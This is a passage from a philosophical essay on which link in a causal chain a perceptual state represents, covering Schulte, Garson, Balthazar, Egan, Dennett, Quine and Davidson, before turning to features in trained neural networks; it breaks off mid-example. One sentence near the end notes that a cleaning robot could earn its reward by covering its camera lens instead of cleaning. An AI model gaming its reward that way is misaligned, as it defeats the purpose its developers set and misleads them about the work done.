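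Research supports the idea that frogs respond to an object's real size. Adams and Maher quote Schulte's 2012 summary of this research. Around 1960, scientists thought the frog's feeding response came almost entirely from retinal cells that react to small, dark, moving spots, and nicknamed these cells "bug detectors". Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot on the retina if a large, distant object causes it, and that they snap at a small object even when it is so close that its spot is large.

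One premise of the argument is that a normal cause has to be present on every occasion that mattered to selection, which Balthazar calls the Breadth Requirement. This goes beyond Schulte's initial definition of a function, which requires only that a system did something in the past and that its doing so helps explain why selection favoured it. Some toads got food by responding to an image 2° high, and others by responding to an image 32° high, so one could say that the system has both functions. Schulte needs to hold that a single function should cover all the successes. That is a reasonable way to describe a mechanism that does one job in varying conditions, but it is an assumption about functions that the facts about toads don't establish.

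Even with this assumption, a disjunction of retinal patterns remains a candidate for what the toad's perceptual state represents. Whenever a worm-like object caused the cells to fire, the toad's retina had an image 2° high, or 32° high, or some height in between, with other features that varied accordingly. Schulte therefore adds that a perceptual state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. "An object 1 centimetre high" is less disjunctive than a long list of images, so on his account the state represents the object.

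Ryder objected to a ban on disjunctive content on the grounds that some contents really are disjunctive, as with jade, which can be either of two minerals. Schulte's rule avoids this objection because it compares candidates, so it allows a disjunctive content when all the other candidates are more disjunctive.

### Constancy that nobody has used

Balthazar points out that constancy helps Schulte only if the animal's ancestors used it. Suppose a species evolved where the light never varied, so that each surface colour always sent the same light to the eye. Its visual system could have coped with changes in lighting but never had to. The colour and the light it sent were then both present on every occasion that mattered to selection, and Schulte's theory gives no reason to say that the visual state represents the colour rather than the light. This remains true if the animals' descendants later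 move somewhere with varied lighting, because the normal causes depend on the earlier period.

Balthazar considers this a minor problem, which Schulte could solve with a small change to the theory or accept. A supporter of Schulte could also say that a mechanism for coping with variation is unlikely to evolve if the variation never happens. This seems right about whole mechanisms, but it doesn't follow for each state that a mechanism produces. Adams and Maher use the example of spheres against Burge. A sphere's outline on the retina is the same from every direction, and it would be odd if perceptions of cubes represented something and perceptions of spheres didn't. The example is also awkward for Schulte, because a circular outline was there every time an ancestor saw something as a sphere, so it remains a candidate for what that perception represents.

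Schulte could answer that selection favoured the whole mechanism for seeing shapes. One rule links the mechanism's states to shapes, and a perception of a sphere would get its content from that rule, even if the history of that type of perception alone would leave the content open. Millikan treats the bee dance in a similar way, so that a dance can indicate a place that no bee has danced about before. But this answer would mean giving up the test as Schulte states it, which depends on what was present each time a particular type of state occurred.

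### Garson's objections and Schulte's reply

Garson thinks that Schulte has adopted Dretske's 1986 argument and narrowed it without a reason. Dretske's argument applies to any mechanism that turns several sensory inputs into one state. A constancy mechanism does this, typically within a single sense. So does the mechanism that puts a kangaroo rat in the same state whether it sees or hears a rattlesnake. The argument that the state can't be about any one of the inputs is the same in both cases. Garson compares Schulte to someone who takes an argument that knowledge requires true belief and uses it unchanged to conclude that knowledge requires justified true belief. That person needs a further argument for the extra condition.

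Schulte can reply that he doesn't discuss states that several senses can produce because his theory covers only perceptual states. Garson anticipates this reply and answers that, other things being equal, a more general theory is better because it shows what apparently different cases have in common.

There may be a better reason for the restriction. A device that reacts to one sight or one sound just has two triggers. A mechanism for size constancy works over a continuous range of image sizes and distances, including new combinations, and distinguishes a change in an object's size from a change in its distance. It is much more natural to say that this mechanism responds to size than that the two-trigger device responds to snakes. But the toad argument doesn't use this reason. It relies only on the fact that no retinal pattern is common to every case, and Garson is right that the argument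 works equally well for the rattlesnake.

Garson also objects that the naturalness rule is ad hoc, though he thinks it gives the correct result. In his view, Schulte adds it to exclude the disjunction of proximal stimuli and doesn't derive it from anything deeper about content. Dretske had dealt with the disjunction by appealing to animals that can learn new signs. In Garson's version of this solution, the mechanism that all kangaroo rats share has the function of responding to whatever stimuli learning recruits, not to a fixed list. Garson concludes that Neander's theory should adopt Dretske's solution instead of Schulte's.

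Schulte (2022) replies in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* that these criticisms fail, and that Garson's alternative faces an empirical problem and a problem of changing response functions.

Garson's alternative depends on the empirical claim that the animal can connect new stimuli to the very state whose content is in question. A rat may learn to run from a smell without the smell producing the visual state that a snake produces, since the smell could act on the rat's fear or movements by another path. It is doubtful that learning can add arbitrary new triggers for a state like the toad's T5(2) firing or a person's visual perception of an object's size, which are the states that Neander's theory is about. Garson says the solution applies only to animals with the right sort of learning, so he could accept that other animals' perceptions have no determinate distal content. That would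 be a serious drawback for someone who wants to explain what perception represents in general.

The other difficulty is that learning can plausibly create functions, as Dretske said in 1988. If a rat keeps a new response to a smell because the smell led it away from snakes, its visual or olfactory system may now have the function of producing R in response to that smell. The system's functions would then change whenever its list of stimuli does, and no single content would need to stay the same throughout. Garson could count only the functions that evolution gave the species. But his own description of that evolved function mentions whatever stimuli learning recruits. A critic can therefore say that R means "a recruited stimulus is present". Open-ended learning can't exclude this content any more than it could exclude "a stimulus of a kind that usually comes from rattlesnakes is present".

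### Balthazar's two surfaces

Garson's description picks out stimuli by a higher-level property they share, though the stimuli may otherwise be quite different. Balthazar argues against Schulte using a case with a much simpler pattern of the same kind.

Two surfaces, A and B, fill someone's visual field. A is white and has a reflectance of 1, so it reflects all the light that falls on it. B is middle grey and has a reflectance of 0.5. The amount of light each surface sends to the eye, its luminance, is its reflectance multiplied by the intensity of the light falling on it. At first, light of intensity 6 falls evenly on both, so A has a luminance of 6 and B has a luminance of 3. When the intensity drops to 3, their luminances drop to 3 and 1.5.

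A viewer without colour constancy would see A turn from white to grey, since A now sends as much light to the eye as B did before. But A's luminance is still twice B's. A visual system can use this ratio to keep the colours steady by treating whatever has the highest luminance in the scene as white, and everything else as a shade of grey that depends on its luminance relative to the highest. Vision scientists proposed this rule as an early explanation of how people see whites and greys. It gives the right result as long as the light is even and the scene contains something white.

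It gives the wrong result when the light is uneven. Suppose light of intensity 3 falls on A and light of intensity 9 on B.

| Light on A | Light on B | A returns | B returns | What looks white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | B |

In the last row, the grey surface looks white and the white one looks grey. Most people would call this an illusion, because they take the viewer's state, W, to represent that a surface is white.

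But on all three occasions, the part of the light that led to W had the highest luminance in the scene. Schulte is right that no fixed amount of light was present each time, but a certain relation between amounts of light was, and it is just as proximal. Whenever a white surface led the viewer's ancestors into W, it did so by having the highest luminance. So this property also meets the Breadth Requirement, and responding to it is as much a function of the visual system as responding to white surfaces. If W represents the highest luminance, the viewer in the last row has made no mistake.

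In effect, the many routes from the surface to the state have become one route again:

```
white surface  →  highest luminance in the scene  →  W
```

Once we know which part of the scene has the highest luminance, learning whether the surface there is white doesn't help us predict whether W occurs. This is the same screening off that defeated the statistical theories. Schulte's rule of immediacy adds to the problem by favoring the luminance, which is nearer to W than the surface is.

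The argument doesn't depend much on the particular rule. Balthazar notes that more recent models of colour constancy also use features of the stimulation that stay steady while the lighting changes. Some calculate a single statistic from the receptors' responses, and Bayesian models use all the information in those responses.

The same point applies to size, as in Schulte's toad. To tell a small near object from a large distant one, the toad's visual system needs some signal that varies with distance. Multiplying image height by distance gives nearly the same result in Schulte's two cases, about 57 for the 2° image and 56 for the 32° image. So although the image heights and distance signals differ between the two cases, their combination has something in common.

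The stimulations that lead a constancy mechanism to produce a state R always share some proximal property. If the mechanism works reliably, they all belong to the set of stimulations from which it produces R. However much they vary, this shared property remains a candidate for what R represents. The claim that constancy leaves nothing proximal in common is therefore false if any property will do. Schulte needs the common proximal property always to be a poorer candidate than the distal one, which makes the naturalness rule much more important than it seemed when it was only needed to exclude a list of images.

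### Several independent cues

Balthazar admits that a viewer who relied on highest luminance alone would have illusions in most natural scenes, and that someone might doubt whether such a poor system represents anything. He replies that the argument could use a more complicated mechanism instead. But the argument may not reach the same result with that mechanism.

Suppose that W occurs if a surface has the highest luminance or if a different kind of cue, perhaps from shadows, indicates that it is white. Each cue accompanies 90 per cent of white surfaces, independently of the other. Then W occurs for 99 per cent of white surfaces, and the surface has the highest luminance in only about 91 per cent of those cases. Neither cue is now present every time W occurs, so neither meets the Breadth Requirement, but the white surface still does.

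The remaining proximal candidate is the disjunction "one cue or the other". Unlike the ratio between two luminances, this disjunction looks unnatural, because the two cues may have nothing in common except that white surfaces tend to produce both. The more cues a visual system uses, and the more they differ, the more strongly Schulte's rule counts against the proximal candidate.

A critic can try to find a single property that the varied proximal stimulations share. Visual systems probably combine cues by weighing them, so the common property could be that the weighted total is high enough. For an ideal Bayesian system, we could describe it as stimulation that makes a white surface the most probable cause. This description is short only because it mentions white surfaces. Describing the same property in terms of light alone might take a very long formula. Schulte can argue that any unity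 the proximal property has comes from the distal one, and that the proximal property is therefore less natural.

This seems to be the best reply to Balthazar, but it has two limits. First, it implies that a simple visual system with one cue represents patterns of light, or nothing determinate, while a complicated one represents surfaces. Dretske accepted something like this about his bacterium, so it may not be a serious problem, though many animals may have visual systems too simple to represent surfaces on this view. Second, the reply applies only to the stimulation. If the brain combines the cues into one total, some neural state probably corresponds to that total. This state is present every time and needn't be disjunctive. Schulte's conclusion excludes it by mentioning only "external" states. But that restriction needs a justification, as the similar one in Eliasmith's theory did, unless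 the state whose content is in question is the total itself.

### When constancy is incomplete

The examples so far assume that constancy is perfect in good conditions. Adams and Maher stress that it often isn't, even in a visual system that is working well. Psychologists call this under-constancy. Stephen Palmer, a vision scientist they quote, describes it as a compromise between matching the stimulation and matching the distant object.

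Suppose that a plate 10 centimetres wide produces a certain visual state at a distance of one metre. At four metres the plate looks slightly smaller, and only a plate 11 centimetres wide produces the same state. The two occasions have no exact width in common, but the proximal stimulations do share a property, which is that this visual system produces that state from them. If we require a cause that is strictly the same every time, this under-constancy counts against the distal candidate but not the proximal one.

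Schulte could say that the state represents a width of roughly 10 to 11 centimetres. A range of widths is disjunctive only in a harmless sense, since the widths differ slightly along one scale, and perceptions of size are seldom precise. This reply is plausible when constancy is nearly complete. As constancy gets weaker, the range gets wider, and at some point it becomes hard to say that the state represents the object's width at all.

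### Appeals to selection and to counterfactuals

Neander's own rule would directly imply that W represents white in Balthazar's case. Responding to the highest luminance was useful to the viewer's ancestors only as a means of responding to white surfaces, and not the other way round. If they ate white berries, for example, going for the brightest thing fed them when it was white but not when it was a brightly lit grey stone.

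Schulte can't simply borrow Neander's rule, because he rejected it for going too far in the potassium case. If he applied it before his own rule of immediacy, it would already have ruled out the red surface. He would have to apply it only to light and sense organs. This would give the contents he wants, but he would then need to defend stopping at the surface of the object, which is what a solution to the distality problem is supposed to explain.

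In the berry case, one could also say that W represents white because white things fed the animal. This would solve the problem by looking at what the animal does with W, as Millikan and Shea do, but it would bring back the worry that the animal represents food and not colour, which theories like Neander's and Schulte's are meant to avoid.

A seminar paper at the University of Oslo (2023) proposed to save informational teleosemantics with a solution based on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. The most direct counterfactual test doesn't help with the two surfaces. W would not have occurred if A had been white without having the highest luminance, but it would have occurred if A had had the highest luminance without being white. By Neander's test for properties, the viewer therefore responds to the luminance. A counterfactual solution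 has to concern something other than what would produce W. It could concern whether selection would still have favoured the visual system if white surfaces had stopped having the highest luminance, or if the highest luminance had stopped coming from white surfaces. In the berry example, either change would have made the response useless, so this doesn't separate the two candidates. The solution would have to compare two ancestors in an environment where the highest luminance no longer came from white surfaces. An ancestor that responded to white surfaces in some other way would still have been fed, while one that responded to the highest luminance would not. That comparison favours the surface, but it depends on which response would have been worth having, so it comes close to Neander's ranking of means and ends.

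### Whether surfaces are more natural than patterns of light

If the other replies don't rule out every proximal property, Schulte has to show that the distal property is more natural. Balthazar denies that he can, partly because having the highest luminance isn't obviously disjunctive. It is relational, since it depends on the rest of the scene, but many philosophers count some relations, such as spatial distance, among the most natural properties.

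Balthazar argues that even if relational properties were less natural, the causes of a surface's colour would be less natural too, because they also involve a relation between energies, much like the relation between luminances. In the thin outer layer of an object, an electron can absorb a photon only if the photon's energy matches the gap between the electron's energy level and a vacant higher one. If an object's atoms have vacant levels 2.2 and 3.0 electron volts above the occupied one, the object absorbs photons of about those energies from white light and reflects the rest, which gives it its colour. The electron's own energy doesn't determine which photons it can absorb. An electron with an energy of 2 electron volts can absorb visible light if there is a vacant level 2 electron volts higher, but not if the only vacant level is 4 electron volts higher.

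Someone might answer that colour is a surface's disposition to reflect certain proportions of light, whatever explains that disposition. The disposition belongs to the object alone, so it isn't relational in the same way. Balthazar replies that objects can share this disposition for very different reasons, such as the gaps between energy levels, the vibration of bonded atoms, or structures about as large as a wavelength of light. Philosophers such as Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis regard properties with such varied bases as relatively unnatural, while Fodor and others disagree. The disposition may lose as much naturalness by being disjunctive as it gains by not being relational.

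The example from chemistry is less convincing than the counterexample. Both energy levels belong to the same atom, so an object would keep its surface properties even if everything around it changed. A patch of light, by contrast, can stop having the highest luminance without changing at all, because someone brings a brighter surface into view. Balthazar could try to remove this difference between the candidates by treating the whole array of light at the eye as what W is about, since whether one part of an array is brighter than the others depends on nothing outside the array. In any case, Schulte explained naturalness as not being disjunctive, so to use this difference he would have to add that a natural property must also not depend on other things.

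Colour may be a bad case for Schulte. Surfaces with different reflectances can look exactly the same, so philosophers who identify colours with physical properties often identify each shade with a set of reflectances, which makes the distal candidate disjunctive. Size is a better case because being 1 centimetre high is about as simple as a physical property can be, while the proximal candidate has to combine the height of an image with a separate signal for distance. The naturalness rule may therefore assign distal contents more securely to perceptions of size and shape than to perceptions of colour. But nobody thinks that people see the sizes of objects and yet see only patterns of light when they see colours.

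How disjunctive a property looks also depends on the terms we use to describe it. If we use ratios, Balthazar's first two scenes share a simple property, which is that one patch is twice as bright as the other. If we use absolute amounts of light, that same property becomes a long list of alternatives, such as 6 here and 3 there, or 3 here and 1.5 there. Schulte has to hold that some terms match the world's own divisions better than others, regardless of which terms anyone finds convenient. Lewis and others have defended that view on general grounds. But a theorist who rejects it will say that the surface, rather than the light, seemed the natural candidate because of the terms we chose.

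## Views on which the theorist or interpreter chooses the link

R has real causal and statistical relations to the dog, the light and the retinal pattern, but several philosophers think that neither these relations nor any other natural fact settles which link R is about. On these views, someone who explains or interprets the person's behaviour picks a link, usually for good reasons, and someone with other purposes could pick a different one. Frances Egan, who doubted that Shea's unmediated explanations mark a difference in the world, has developed a view of this kind for cognitive science.

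### Egan's functions and glosses

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan asks what a computational theory of vision or movement contains. One of her examples is a filter in early vision that David Marr described in 1982. The filter takes the light intensity at each point of the retinal image, smooths the image, and calculates a quantity that changes sign wherever the intensity changes sharply. Later stages use these sign changes, called "zero-crossings", to find edges. Marr's official description of the filter is purely mathematical and says that it applies a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

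On Egan's account, a physical system computes a function if we can match its states with numbers so that its causal transitions follow the function. For example, whenever an adding machine enters the states matched with 2 and 3, they cause it to enter the state matched with 5. Egan says such states have mathematical content, which doesn't depend on the environment. Marr's filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or as part of a system for hearing. In another of her examples, the brain works out how to reach for an object by subtracting the hand's position from the object's. A sailor could do the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure.

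To explain how the filter helps anyone see, Egan adds facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as the fact that sharp changes in intensity often occur at the boundaries of objects. She counts these facts as part of the theory. But she treats the claim that a state represents an edge as a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability the theorist set out to explain. The state's causal history contains both distal and proximal candidates for what it represents, and Egan thinks no natural relation favours one of them.

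The purpose of the explanation often determines which link a theorist chooses. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan considers a state that cats cause by way of catlike patterns on the retina. Theorists will typically say that the state represents a cat, because they want to explain how the animal deals successfully with its surroundings. At other times a proximal gloss is more useful. The state that Marr labelled EDGE can result from a change in depth, surface orientation, lighting or reflectance. If a state's distal causes are too varied, a theorist may prefer to say that it represents a discontinuity in the image, which helps readers follow what the system is doing at that stage. Schulte also considered how disjunctive a candidate content is, but he thought this helped to determine the content, while for Egan it affects only which description is convenient.

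Egan also imagines a mechanism called Visua, which computes depth and whose states correlate with edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows, and this helps the animals there to see. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. The book sells badly because readers on each planet need an appendix to connect edgedows with the things around them. Egan thinks "edgedow" is as scientifically respectable as "edge", just less convenient. Millikan or Shea could answer that the two mechanisms have different contents, because edges helped the users of one and shadows helped the users of the other. Edges, shadows and edgedows are all distal, so the example doesn't show that the choice between a cat and a retinal pattern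 is also one of convenience.

Egan's 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, extends the view to everyday talk about beliefs and to perceptual experience. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* sums up the view in three claims: no special relation has to connect a mental state with what it is about, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and people always attribute content for some practical purpose. Chirimuuta's *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal* quotes a passage where Egan allows that a creature's activity can be directed at things in its environment. But this directedness doesn't determine when a state is correct until somebody adds a gloss.

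Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation* compares attributing a belief with measuring a temperature. An object at 20°C has a real temperature, but the number 20 belongs to the scale, not the object. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that choosing a scale seems more arbitrary than choosing which belief to attribute, and asks what the equivalent of different scales would be. The comparison also fits the distality problem poorly. A formula converts Celsius into Fahrenheit, so a correct reading on one scale is still correct when converted to the other. But "there is a dog" and "there is a certain retinal pattern" can't be two ways of recording the same thing, because a papier-mâché dog makes the first false and the second true.

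### Dennett on what a machine is for

Dennett, who doubted that evolution settles whether a rat's state means "rattlesnake", has a similar view of functions. He imagines an American drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. A metal slug of the right size can cause the same state, which is then an error. The machine's owner later sends it to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, also causes the state. If the machine is there by accident, we might call this an error too. But if someone chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting them is its function, and a US quarter now causes an error, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

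The state's meaning therefore depends on what people use the machine for. Dennett thinks the same is true of animals, with natural selection in place of the owner. But natural selection has no plans we could look up. We decide what it selected a trait for by asking what design would have been sensible, and this is already interpretation. Where two answers explain an animal's behaviour equally well, he thinks no deeper fact settles which is right. His example compares one coin with another, but the reasoning applies just as well to a coin and the pressure it puts on a sensor.

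Millikan replies that there is a fact about what selection favoured, even if we may be unable to discover it. She also argues that interpretation depends on facts about design, and not the reverse. Suppose the marks on the only visible corner of a sheet of paper match the streets round a friend's house in Stockholm. We can expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if we think it is a map. Similarly, an animal's sensible behaviour so far gives us a reason to expect more of it only if selection or learning designed the animal to behave sensibly.

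This is a good argument that there are facts about design, but it doesn't show that those facts determine whether a state is about the dog or the retinal pattern. Selection can favour a system for responding to both, as Neander accepted. Millikan still needs her claim that content depends on what makes the consumer succeed.

### How much indeterminacy is harmless

Defenders of biological theories, such as Shea and Bergman, don't mind if it is indeterminate whether the content of a frog's state is "fly" or "flying nutritious object". Orlandi uses this kind of tolerance against Egan. She argues that even if we can't specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on what we want to explain. The way the mechanism works, and the system and environment it works in, still make some contents more plausible than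 others.

We could try to treat the distality problem in the same way and leave R indeterminate between the dog and the retinal pattern. An occurrence of R would then be accurate if both were present and inaccurate if both were absent. If only one was present, there would be no fact about whether R was accurate. The three-link chain from the discussion of statistical theories shows how often each would happen:

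| Is there a dog? | Is the retinal pattern present? | Share of R's occurrences | Is R accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 76.1% | yes |
| no | yes | 16.9% | no fact |
| yes | no | 0.2% | no fact |
| no | no | 6.8% | no |

If R means "dog", it is mistaken in 23.7 per cent of its occurrences. On the tolerant view, about seven in ten of these would no longer count as mistakes, including every case in which something else looks just like a dog, which is the standard example of perceptual error. Indeterminacy about the frog is a much smaller problem, because a frog that snaps at a lead pellet is mistaken whether its state means "fly" or "flying nutritious object". Indeterminacy may also matter little for Dretske's bacterium, since few people have a firm opinion about whether a bar magnet makes a bacterium misrepresent anything.

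### Quine's stimulations and Davidson's objects

Dennett often cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that translation is indeterminate. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests. Quine also had a long dispute with Davidson about which link in the causal chain matters to meaning.

In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, Quine imagines a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary. The linguist suspects that "Gavagai" has to do with rabbits, asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes when a native speaker agrees. Vilardo (2022), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, quotes Quine's advice to think of what prompts the agreement as "stimulations and not rabbits". A fake rabbit can produce the same stimulation as a real one, and a change of angle or lighting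 can alter the native's answer even if the rabbit is the same. Quine defined a sentence's stimulus meaning as the stimulations that would make a person accept it, together with those that would make the person reject it.

But the linguist and the native have different nerve endings, so they can't share stimulations. Quine recognised in 1965 that matching their stimulations would require their receptors to correspond, which is implausible and surely ought not to matter. Davidson instead proposed a distal theory, on which two speakers' sentences mean the same if the same objects and events would lead both to accept them.

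Davidson also argued that Quine's proximal theory leads to scepticism. Suppose that foxes give one woman the stimulations that dogs give everybody else. If stimulations determine meaning, the sentence she utters when she sees a fox means "That's a dog", so it is false even though it fits her stimulations. Anyone who notices this has to wonder whether their own sentences are false in the same way.

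In *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, Bergström replies that Davidson's argument requires two people to have the same stimulus meaning, which is impossible because a stimulus meaning consists of sets of one person's receptors. He suggests that stimulations determine when each person would accept a sentence, and that two people mean the same by it if they would accept it on the same occasions. Davidson had already described a similar proposal as a distal theory in disguise, because it compares speakers by the external situations they share.

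Bergström gives two examples against the distal theory. In the first, he looks out of the window and thinks that it is raining, but someone is watering the lawn. His sentence still means that it is raining, though rain didn't cause him to accept it. In the second, something such as a strange pair of spectacles makes green things stimulate a man's senses as red things used to, and he calls them red. If the distant cause determines meaning, his "That's red" now means "That's green". If the stimulation determines meaning, the meaning hasn't changed and he is mistaken about the colour, which Bergström finds more plausible. Even so, Bergström doubts that the two theories differ on any real fact in such cases.

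A distal theorist can avoid both results by appealing to usual or past causes instead of present ones. The spectacles example also doesn't show that the sentence is about stimulations. The man is having the same stimulations as before, so he is mistaken only if "That's red" is about the green thing in front of him. Stimulations could therefore help determine what a sentence means even if the sentence isn't about them.

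Quine drew much the same distinction in a note that Vilardo and Bergström both quote. He writes that his observation sentences "treat of the distal world", and that locating the stimulus at the nerve endings is irrelevant to this. He later proposed that speakers with different nerve endings can agree about the rabbit because natural selection has given them similar standards for which perceptions count as alike. Vilardo thinks that Quine was mainly interested in how people get from sensory evidence to scientific theories, and so never directly answered Davidson's question about what determines content.

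### Two speakers and one object

Davidson's own answer was triangulation, which Fodor later adapted by replacing the second person with a counterfactual version of the first. James, in *Triangulating Triangulation*, quotes Davidson's description of a three-way relation in which two or more creatures respond at the same time to a common distal stimulus and to one another's responses. With a dog, the causal part looks like this:

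```
                      ↗  light and first retina   →  first speaker's response
open gate  →  dog
                      ↘  light and second retina  →  second speaker's response
```

Traced back from the speakers, the two chains first meet at the dog. James (2016), in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, reports that the philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal read Davidson as holding that an expression relates to the last common cause of what reaches the teacher's and the learner's senses when the learner acquires the expression. This criterion excludes the retinal patterns, which are too near, and the gate, which is too far back.

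As a purely causal test, this has the same trouble with a dog on television as Fodor's version does, because the causal chains meet at the screen. Even when the dog is in the yard, both speakers respond to its coat and movements as well as to the whole animal, and the point where the chains cross doesn't determine which of these they are talking about. Two toads facing the same worm would also pass the test, though Davidson thought creatures without language have no thoughts.

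Føllesdal also raised a problem about error. If a tree hides a rabbit from the native but not from the linguist, the native will say no to "Gavagai?", and a linguist who matches answers with rabbits has to count this against the correct translation. Quine avoids the problem because he matches answers with stimulations, and the native's stimulation comes from the tree.

According to James, Davidson used the case in which two creatures that usually respond together respond differently, giving each a chance to discover that one of them is wrong. A creature on its own has no such check, since whatever seems similar to it counts as similar. Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* separates this argument about how we come to have the concept of objective truth from the use of triangulation to settle which cause a thought is about. James thinks that neither works without the other and that both require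 the creatures to communicate in language.

If James is right, triangulation can't meet Fodor's requirement that an account of content avoid terms for meaning, because it explains what R is about by supposing that people already understand one another, and understanding someone is itself a state with content. Failing that requirement may not have troubled Davidson, who agreed with Føllesdal that causes alone can't pick out objects. *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (Verheggen 2018) presents triangulation as the second step of Davidson's argument. The first step starts from what an interpreter can work out about a speaker.

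Suppose an eye doctor is learning a patient's language and can watch his retina as he speaks. She might find that one of his words correlates more reliably with certain retinal patterns than with dogs. She would still translate it as "dog" if he also seemed to say that the thing barks, needs feeding and is still there when he shuts his eyes. But she would then be relying on her interpretation of his other sentences as well as on what causes him to use the word.

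### When the stimulation and the object come apart

The interpreter's choice isn't arbitrary, because some interpretations lead to better predictions than others. Suppose a woman sees a papier-mâché dog from her window and goes into state R. If we want to predict only whether she will go into R, the retinal pattern is the better guide, as in Quine's case of the fake rabbit. But when she goes out and touches the thing, she will change her mind, even if it looks the same as before. And if a real dog walks behind a hedge, the retinal pattern disappears, but she will still expect to find a dog there.

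We can predict both reactions if we take her to believe that there is a dog. If we take her to believe only that a certain pattern is present, we have to add beliefs about where such patterns come from that most people don't have. With a simpler animal, the two descriptions may support the same predictions about behaviour. This may be true of a toad if its cell fires exactly when certain light reaches its eye and nothing the toad does later corrects a false alarm.

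Egan can accept all this. She doesn't think that any gloss will do, since she says a state could represent a stock index only if it tracked share prices. She claims that which candidate the facts favour depends on what we want to explain. A realist can reply that our interests affect which questions we ask, but not their answers. Whatever our reason for asking why the woman goes outside, the answer is the same. But to rule out Egan's view, the realist also needs a reason to let one question determine content, as Shea does with his standard for explaining success at a task.

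### Whether a chosen content does any work

On Egan's view, a state can be mistaken only relative to a gloss. In low light, a shadow may cause the state EDGE. The state misrepresents the shadow if the gloss is "edge", but is accurate if the gloss is "discontinuity in the image". The filter computes the same function either way. The gloss "edge" is useful here because the system has failed at the task we are explaining, seeing what is where. This seems a reasonable account of error in early vision, but it is harder to accept for the woman at the window, who has surely made a mistake whether or not anyone explains her behaviour.

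In a comment on Egan's précis, a reader objects that anyone who describes something as a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted the animal. Egan agrees that theorists describe the ability they want to explain in terms of content, but she denies that their explanation therefore contains content. But if the theorist starts from the fact that a woman can see dogs, the explanation already assumes that she sees the dog and not the light. Egan can then explain why theorists say that R is about the dog, but not why the woman sees the dog instead of the light.

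Egan also holds that content doesn't causally explain anything. R makes the woman go outside because of its physical properties, and she usually finds a dog there because R correlates with dogs. Egan admits that such an account can seem to leave out what we wanted to understand, but she thinks biochemistry seemed to leave out life in the same way. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that deflating content removes a crucial reason for positing representations, and so supports the view that some cognition has no content. Egan excludes content from the theory because scientists don't use it to tell representations apart and no natural relation makes it determinate. Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts these two tests but argues that content passes them in some studies.

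Other critics doubt that Egan can keep the theory separate from the gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think realism about the internal states is in tension with her pragmatic view of their content. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, points out that if content helps determine what a system computes, and content is a gloss, then computation is partly a gloss too. Egan answers in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies* that theorists want their theories to hold even in environments where a particular gloss would not apply, as with Visua on the other planet.

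If R is about the dog because a theorist describes it that way, the theorist's own thought also needs explaining, as does the thought of a driver who reads a fuel gauge. Appealing to a second theorist only postpones the explanation. Egan can reply that the theorist's thoughts also have content only relative to a gloss. This reply is consistent, because a physical creature adds the gloss, and a computational theory could describe that creature's brain without mentioning content.

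But this view also makes it hard to see how anyone's thoughts are really about anything. According to *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, the pragmatist agrees with eliminativists that content isn't real, and keeps talking about it only because this is useful. Egan denies that her view makes representations fictional, since the internal states exist and cause behaviour. But nobody had questioned that the internal state R exists, and her reply doesn't show that R is about the dog.

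## The causal chains behind features in trained networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks often say that part of a network represents dogs, or Texas, or the truth of a sentence. These claims face the distality problem because activity inside a network, like R, has nearer and farther causes. But a network is much easier to examine than a brain, since a researcher can record every number in it, change any of them, and rerun the same input.

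### Activations, features and probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which calculates a long list of numbers from the previous layer's list. These numbers are the network's activations for that input. In a language model, they come between the words that go in and the words that come out, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. The calculations depend on the network's weights, which training adjusts and which normally stay fixed afterwards.

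A feature is a single unit in a layer, or a direction (a weighted combination of units), that researchers treat as representing something. One way to look for a feature is to train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts some property of the input from the activations. For example, researchers can fit a probe to the activations produced by 800 true and 800 false sentences, then test whether it sorts new sentences correctly.

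A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone choosing a property first. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an autoencoder as a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into a restricted code. In the sparse kind, training penalises using many parts of the code at once, so the autoencoder learns many directions but rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. People can often interpret these directions.

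Researchers can also intervene by changing an activation, for instance by adding or removing a feature, and observing how the output changes.

### Three chains

The causes of a feature depend on what kind of network it is in:

```
image model:  dog → light → pixels → activation

text model:   fact → observer → writer → text → tokens → activation

agent:        state of the world → observation → activation → action → outcome → reward
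```

In the image model, a camera replaces the eye, and pixel values replace the retinal pattern. In the text model, the causal chain passes through people. The model receives only tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a fact can affect them only if someone noticed it and someone wrote about it. The observer may have been mistaken, and the writer may have been lying or writing fiction.

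An agent acts on its surroundings and its developers reward it for the results, so the causal chain continues past the feature's activation to those results, and then to whatever calculates the reward. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on a camera that detects dirt, the robot can earn the reward by removing the dirt or by covering the lens.

We need to separate the chain that shaped a network's weights from the chain that triggers a feature on one occasion. Dogs can be part of both chains for R. But suppose a user types into a text model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome:

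```
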